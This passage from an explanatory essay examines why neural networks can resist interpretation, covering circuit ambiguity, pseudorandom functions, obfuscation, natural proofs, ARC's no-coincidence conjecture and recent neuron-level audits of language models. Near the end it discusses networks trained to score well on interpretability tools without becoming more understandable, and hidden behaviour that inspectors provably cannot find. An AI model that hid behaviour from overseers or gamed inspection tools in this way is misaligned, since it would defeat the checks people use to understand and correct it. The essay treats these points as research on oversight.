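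Stricter tests can remove some of the rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Setting one node at a time breaks the tie, because if A is forced to 0, the full network still works through B but a circuit containing only A fails. The type of test also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's finding that corrupting components one at a time misses parallel pathways like these, while restoring them one at a time finds them all.

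Some ambiguity will remain under any test, because people can describe the same computation at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that the circuit itself always counts as a faithful but useless interpretation. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude these harmless differences by fixing the level of description.

They found that the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

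Language models are too large for such a complete count. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) instead takes groups of neurons that researchers would present as an explanation, in pre-trained models from three families, and tests every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of alternatives also depends on the tolerance of the test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, accepts a circuit if pruning the rest of the model reduces accuracy by no more than a set amount, which can allow more alternatives than requiring exact agreement would.

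Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Engineers may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. But rival explanations of a network may agree only on the cases tested so far. If another layer used the exact output of the XOR network, for example, the same swap would give that layer −1 where the gate explanation predicts 0.

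## What pseudorandomness rules out for readers of networks

Too many explanations fit a small XOR network. For some other functions, cryptographers have proved that, if certain problems are hard, no efficient method can find any useful description from inputs and outputs alone. These proofs apply much more directly to people who see only a network's outputs than to people who have its weights.

### Functions that pass for random

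Alan Turing once set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another one. He said he would "defy anyone to learn" enough from the replies to predict new ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, made this kind of challenge precise in 1984. They considered a family of functions with one member Fₛ for each key s. The family is pseudorandom if it meets two conditions:

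- Anyone who has s can compute Fₛ(x) quickly for any input x.
- No efficient tester who lacks s can tell Fₛ from a function chosen completely at random, even if the tester picks each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

They also showed how to build such a family from any secure generator G that stretches a random string to twice its length. Here is a toy generator, far too small to be secure:

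| s | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(s) | 0111 | 1100 | 1001 | 0010 |

Each input bit determines which half of G's output to keep, the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. With the key 10 and the input 011, we start by running G on 10, which gives 1001. The first input bit is 0, so we keep 10. Running G on 10 gives 1001 again, and the second bit is 1, so we keep 01. G(01) is 1100, and the third bit is 1, so the output is 00. With a 128-bit key and 128-bit inputs, the same short program defines a table of 2¹²⁸ entries and can compute any entry with only 128 runs of G.

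Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* explains that pseudorandom function families exist exactly when one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical output, as MD5 seems to be. The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, which would be false if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve (P = NP).

### From predicting to codebreaking

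Suppose an efficient learning method, given the outputs of Fₛ on a few thousand inputs, could predict a yes-or-no output correctly on 60% of new ones. A tester could run this method on an unknown function and check 1,000 of its predictions. About 600 would be right if the function were Fₛ, but only about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, if it were random, because a random function's earlier outputs carry no information about new ones. The tester could therefore tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. This is why Bogdanov and Rosen describe any learning algorithm as a potential attack on pseudorandom functions.

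The obstacle is computation, because a little data is enough in principle. If the key has 128 bits, a wrong key fits one yes-or-no example about half the time and 150 examples with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that any wrong key fits all 150 is about one in four million. The examples almost certainly determine the key, but nobody knows a much faster way to find it than trying keys one by one.

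*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the usual framework for such questions. A class of functions is learnable if one efficient algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, will probably find a rule that is wrong on at most a chosen small fraction of new inputs from the same source. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of negative result. Some show only that learning is hard if the algorithm must state its rule in a particular form. Those based on cryptography hold for any form of rule that is quick to evaluate, so a better language for explanations would not get around them.

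Kearns and Valiant note in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that the 1984 construction already gives a result of this stronger kind. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that has a small circuit. They then looked for simpler functions that are equally hard to learn, and found them by treating an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm.

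In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. A toy version of the RSA system encrypts x as x³ mod 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 26. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many numbers as she likes and write each result before its input, as in (8, 2) and (26, 5). These pairs are examples of the decryption function, which a short program can compute as y⁷ mod 33. If she could learn that function from examples, she could read everyone's messages. Cryptographers assume that she can't learn it when the keys are hundreds of digits long.

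Kearns and Valiant extended this argument to threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which they describe as simplified neural networks. Each unit in these circuits outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Learning to predict such a circuit's output even slightly better than chance is hard, unless someone can efficiently solve problems such as inverting RSA. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under similar assumptions, letting the learner choose the inputs doesn't help either.

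These networks needn't be large. With 1,024 neurons for each S-box, as in Shamir's construction, the 160 S-boxes of AES-128 take 163,840 neurons, and the XORs take some more. If AES is as strong as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can produce an explanation from that network's binary inputs and outputs that predicts anything about its outputs on new inputs. Nobody could even confirm from the outputs that the network computes AES under some unknown key, because that would require distinguishing it from a random function.

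These results don't conflict with the attacks that recover a network's weights, which use real-valued inputs and work on networks whose kinks are exposed.

### Reading the weights

All of this requires the key to stay secret. Someone who holds the weights of a plainly built AES network can read the key from them and then describe the whole network using the published standard and those 128 bits. A network can therefore be unpredictable from outside and still have a simple mechanism. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that inventors design general constructions, such as the one from 1984, to be easy for people to analyse because they want to prove things about them.

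The network's owner could try to take this advantage away by obfuscating the network. An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a "virtual black box", so that people could learn nothing from its text that they couldn't also learn by running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

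The proof centers on two functions built around two long secret strings, α and β. The function C outputs β on input α and 0 on everything else. The function D takes a program, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β. People who can only query C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because getting any other output would require guessing α or writing a program that produces β. But anyone who has the text of a program for C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1, so the text reveals something that queries do not. The full proof merges the two functions into one and deals with complications such as programs too long to feed in.

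This result is only slightly encouraging for interpretability researchers. It shows that some programs inevitably reveal some hidden information, but the method uses the program as data without explaining how the program works. The method also works on functions designed for the purpose.

A weaker goal is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator achieves it if, whenever one of two programs of the same length that compute the same function is obfuscated, no efficient tester can tell which program the result came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator, assuming that several well-studied cryptographic problems are hard.

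For a tiny function, an obfuscated program can meet this guarantee and still be perfectly readable. An obfuscator could replace every program that has two input bits with its four-row truth table. That would hide whether an XOR program counted ones or used an OR gate, but not that it computes XOR. For large functions a table is too long, and the guarantee becomes more useful for hiding a secret. Suppose a program Q has the same length as P and computes the same function, and no efficient reader can extract a certain fact from Q. Then no efficient reader can extract it from an obfuscated P. If one could, the same method would work on an obfuscated Q, so anyone who had Q could obfuscate it and extract the fact.

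Programs with a fixed input size can be written as networks, as AES and MD5 have been, so this limits network readers too. If such obfuscation exists, no efficient reader can recover the builder's original mechanism from every network. Obfuscation can also hide a key inside a working program. Bogdanov and Rosen mention that combining it with a special kind of pseudorandom function turns private-key encryption into public-key encryption. The owner publishes an obfuscated program that contains the secret key and encrypts with it, and people who run the program still can't decrypt. However, the known constructions add enormous overhead, so an obfuscated network would look nothing like the ones companies train.

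### Natural proofs

Pseudorandomness had already blocked a method of analysis in complexity theory, where researchers want to prove that particular functions have no small circuit. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that many of these proofs contained a test for simplicity. As Bogdanov and Rosen describe it, the test takes a function's complete table of outputs, accepts every function that has a circuit of the kind in question, and rejects at least half of all functions. It also runs in time polynomial in the table's length. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

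A natural test for small circuits of any kind would break good ciphers. Suppose we fix 108 of the 128 plaintext bits of AES at 0, run through every setting of the other 20, and record the first bit of each ciphertext in a table of 1,048,576 bits. AES has a small circuit under every key, so the test must always accept this table, but it would reject at least half of all random tables of that length. Anyone who could run the test could therefore distinguish AES from a random function. So if pseudorandom functions of the necessary strength exist, nobody can use a natural proof to show that a function lacks a small circuit.

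The same argument applies to testing whether a network's behaviour has a short explanation. Even with the complete table of outputs, no efficient test can accept every table that has a short description and reject most of the others. Finding no pattern in a network's outputs is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Natural tests do work against simpler circuits, and one of them is the avalanche test. According to Bogdanov and Rosen, Ravi Boppana showed that it can distinguish circuits with only a few layers of AND and OR gates from random functions, unless the circuits are enormous. The tester picks two random inputs that differ in one bit and checks whether the outputs agree. They agree half the time for a random function but much more often for these circuits, which shows that the circuits are too simple to be pseudorandom.

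### A coincidence that needs a reason

Obfuscation can make a mechanism hard to find, but that doesn't settle whether every striking behaviour has one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for explanations of neural network behaviour. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates Gowers's idea as a conjecture about circuits.

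The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is invertible, so the whole circuit permutes its inputs, like a block cipher with a fixed key. ARC's random circuits have 3n wires and n² layers, and each layer splits the wires into n random groups of three and applies a gate to each group. With n = 10, a circuit has 30 wires and 1,000 gates. Each gate is one of the 40,320 invertible lookup tables on three bits, as is the toy cipher's S-box. The circuit needs no separate round keys, because XORing a key into three wires before a gate has the same effect as choosing a different gate.

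A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we should expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none at all is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

or about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway, for obvious reasons. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in ten zeros always gives an output that ends in ten ones.

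A reason can also fall short of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other 20 without using those ten. The million inputs then fall into 1,024 groups according to their last 20 bits, and within each group either every input misses or none does. That leaves only 1,024 independent chances of a hit, and the probability that all of them miss is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%. An outcome that seemed absurdly unlikely is therefore unsurprising once we notice this structure.

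In earlier work, ARC called the starting point of such reasoning the presumption of independence. We treat events as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. Differential cryptanalysts do much the same when they multiply probabilities along a trail and later correct the product for other trails with the same input and output differences, although ARC doesn't make this comparison in its post.

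ARC conjectures that a fast program exists that takes a circuit and a string of advice, which serves as a proposed reason why the circuit has property P. For every circuit with property P, some advice of manageable length would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would.

Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would imply that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof that it never does. For any circuit C on n bits, one can build a reversible circuit that runs C on its own first n bits and flips its last n bits unless C outputs 1. This new circuit has property P exactly when C never outputs 1. The actual conjecture is weaker because the checker may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks P, as it probably would for many circuits that ignore their first n bits.

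At n = 10, advice is unnecessary because a computer can try all million inputs. The choice of gates alone also allows about 10^4,605 circuits, so a vast number should have the property by chance, even at odds of one in 10^445. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits and the odds are about one in 10^455,000, so even one circuit having the property by chance would be extremely unlikely. ARC still sees no way to rule this out completely. It therefore expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

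The evidence so far is modest. ARC researcher Eric Neyman reports that the small circuits with property P in ARC's experiments had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. ARC also warns that its wording of the conjecture may fail for an uninteresting reason, as earlier attempts did. The first version was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could handle those without advice by trying a few random inputs.

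Obfuscation wouldn't refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscated a circuit with property P, the advice could consist of the original circuit, the reason it has P, and a record of the obfuscation steps so that the checker could repeat them. The conjecture only requires that such advice exist, and finding it could be as hard as breaking a cipher. Cryptographers are studying the same kind of circuit as a way to hide mechanisms. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating programs by making many small random changes to a reversible circuit without changing what it computes. Their construction relies on a new assumption about the pseudorandomness of long random reversible circuits.

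The surprising fact to explain about a neural network is that it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. ARC wants explanations that account for all of this performance, but it doesn't require that people can understand them. It hopes to use them in calculations, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures. So even if the conjecture holds and extends from circuits to networks, the explanations it guarantees might be useless to a human reader.

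### From hard functions to trained networks

Most trained networks probably don't compute pseudorandom functions. If gradient descent has learned a function from examples, then the function can be learned efficiently, so it isn't pseudorandom on inputs like the training data. An outsider with similar data and enough computing power could train a copy.

The copy would be as opaque as the original, though, and it might behave differently on unusual inputs that neither network's training examples covered. Networks can also compute functions they haven't learned from examples. A language model that worked through AES step by step, with a key in its private instructions, would give answers that no outsider could predict.

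The low sensitivity of transformers also suggests that they differ from pseudorandom functions. Servedio describes a learning algorithm that estimates a function's correlation with every small parity and predicts the function's outputs from those correlations alone. If a function's average sensitivity is 1, parities of ten or more bits account for at most a tenth of its squared correlations. On 40 bits, the algorithm can get about 90% of outputs right by estimating 374 million correlations instead of the trillion needed to cover every parity. A pseudorandom function would have an average sensitivity of about 20, so using only small parities would save almost no work.

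The negative results for readers who have the weights depend on an obfuscator, and gradient descent isn't one. The usual training objective rewards neither hiding a mechanism nor making it readable. But if developers trained a network to score well on an interpretability tool, it might do so without becoming any easier to understand, which would partly restore the adversarial setting those results assume.

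Most people who inspect a network also want to answer a single question, which can be much easier or much harder than explaining the network fully. The designers of AES proved without tracing any particular message that at least 25 S-boxes are active in four rounds. Whether a circuit has Property P is also a single question, but nobody knows an efficient way to answer it in general for large circuits, even when every gate is visible.

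### How readable neurons turned out to be

Research on individual neurons gives some evidence about how close trained networks come to the worst case. For several years, many researchers thought that neurons in language models were too mixed up to study directly. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and traced circuits through them.

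Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further, reporting preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. They suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

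Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and to the way neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Architecture also mattered. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

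Such results are evidence that training does not scramble a network as thoroughly as a cipher scrambles a block, because a cipher's designer could not easily produce them by accident. The 90% figure is less reliable. Cammarata calls it a rough guide rather than a precise measurement, and says it depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it and on what counts as one job.

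Cammarata's colleagues tested more specific claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since text about a topic such as Colorado differs from random text in many ways. Simulating a neuron's activations token by token was harder. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulated activations achieved 73% of the possible repair after the neuron was removed.

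*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in response to two prompts with little in common, one about software for cracking passwords and one about who wrote a Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, which generally represented related concepts.

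Sparsity looks less impressive as a count of neurons than as a percentage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, roughly 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to each token. This is only an illustration, since the 3% comes from a different model. The same study reports that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active MLP untouched in each layer, and that their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons when those MLPs are included.

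Researchers also need to know how often a method finds meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title comes from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Predicting activations on new text is a stronger check than plausibility, but it tests the description of a neuron, not of the whole computation.

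The neurons in the MD5 network are about as readable as neurons get, but knowing what each one holds doesn't tell anyone which phrase produces a given digest. Readable neurons remove one obstacle, the mixing of unrelated concepts in a single neuron, but it is still difficult to follow how hundreds of thousands of them interact.

Neurons may also be least helpful where people most want help. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares the neuron results with one of the field's original aims, anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold on text unlike any in the sample. Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient inspector could find deliberately hidden behaviour in certain kinds of network, even with access to the weights. However,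 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find such behaviour in finetuned language models.
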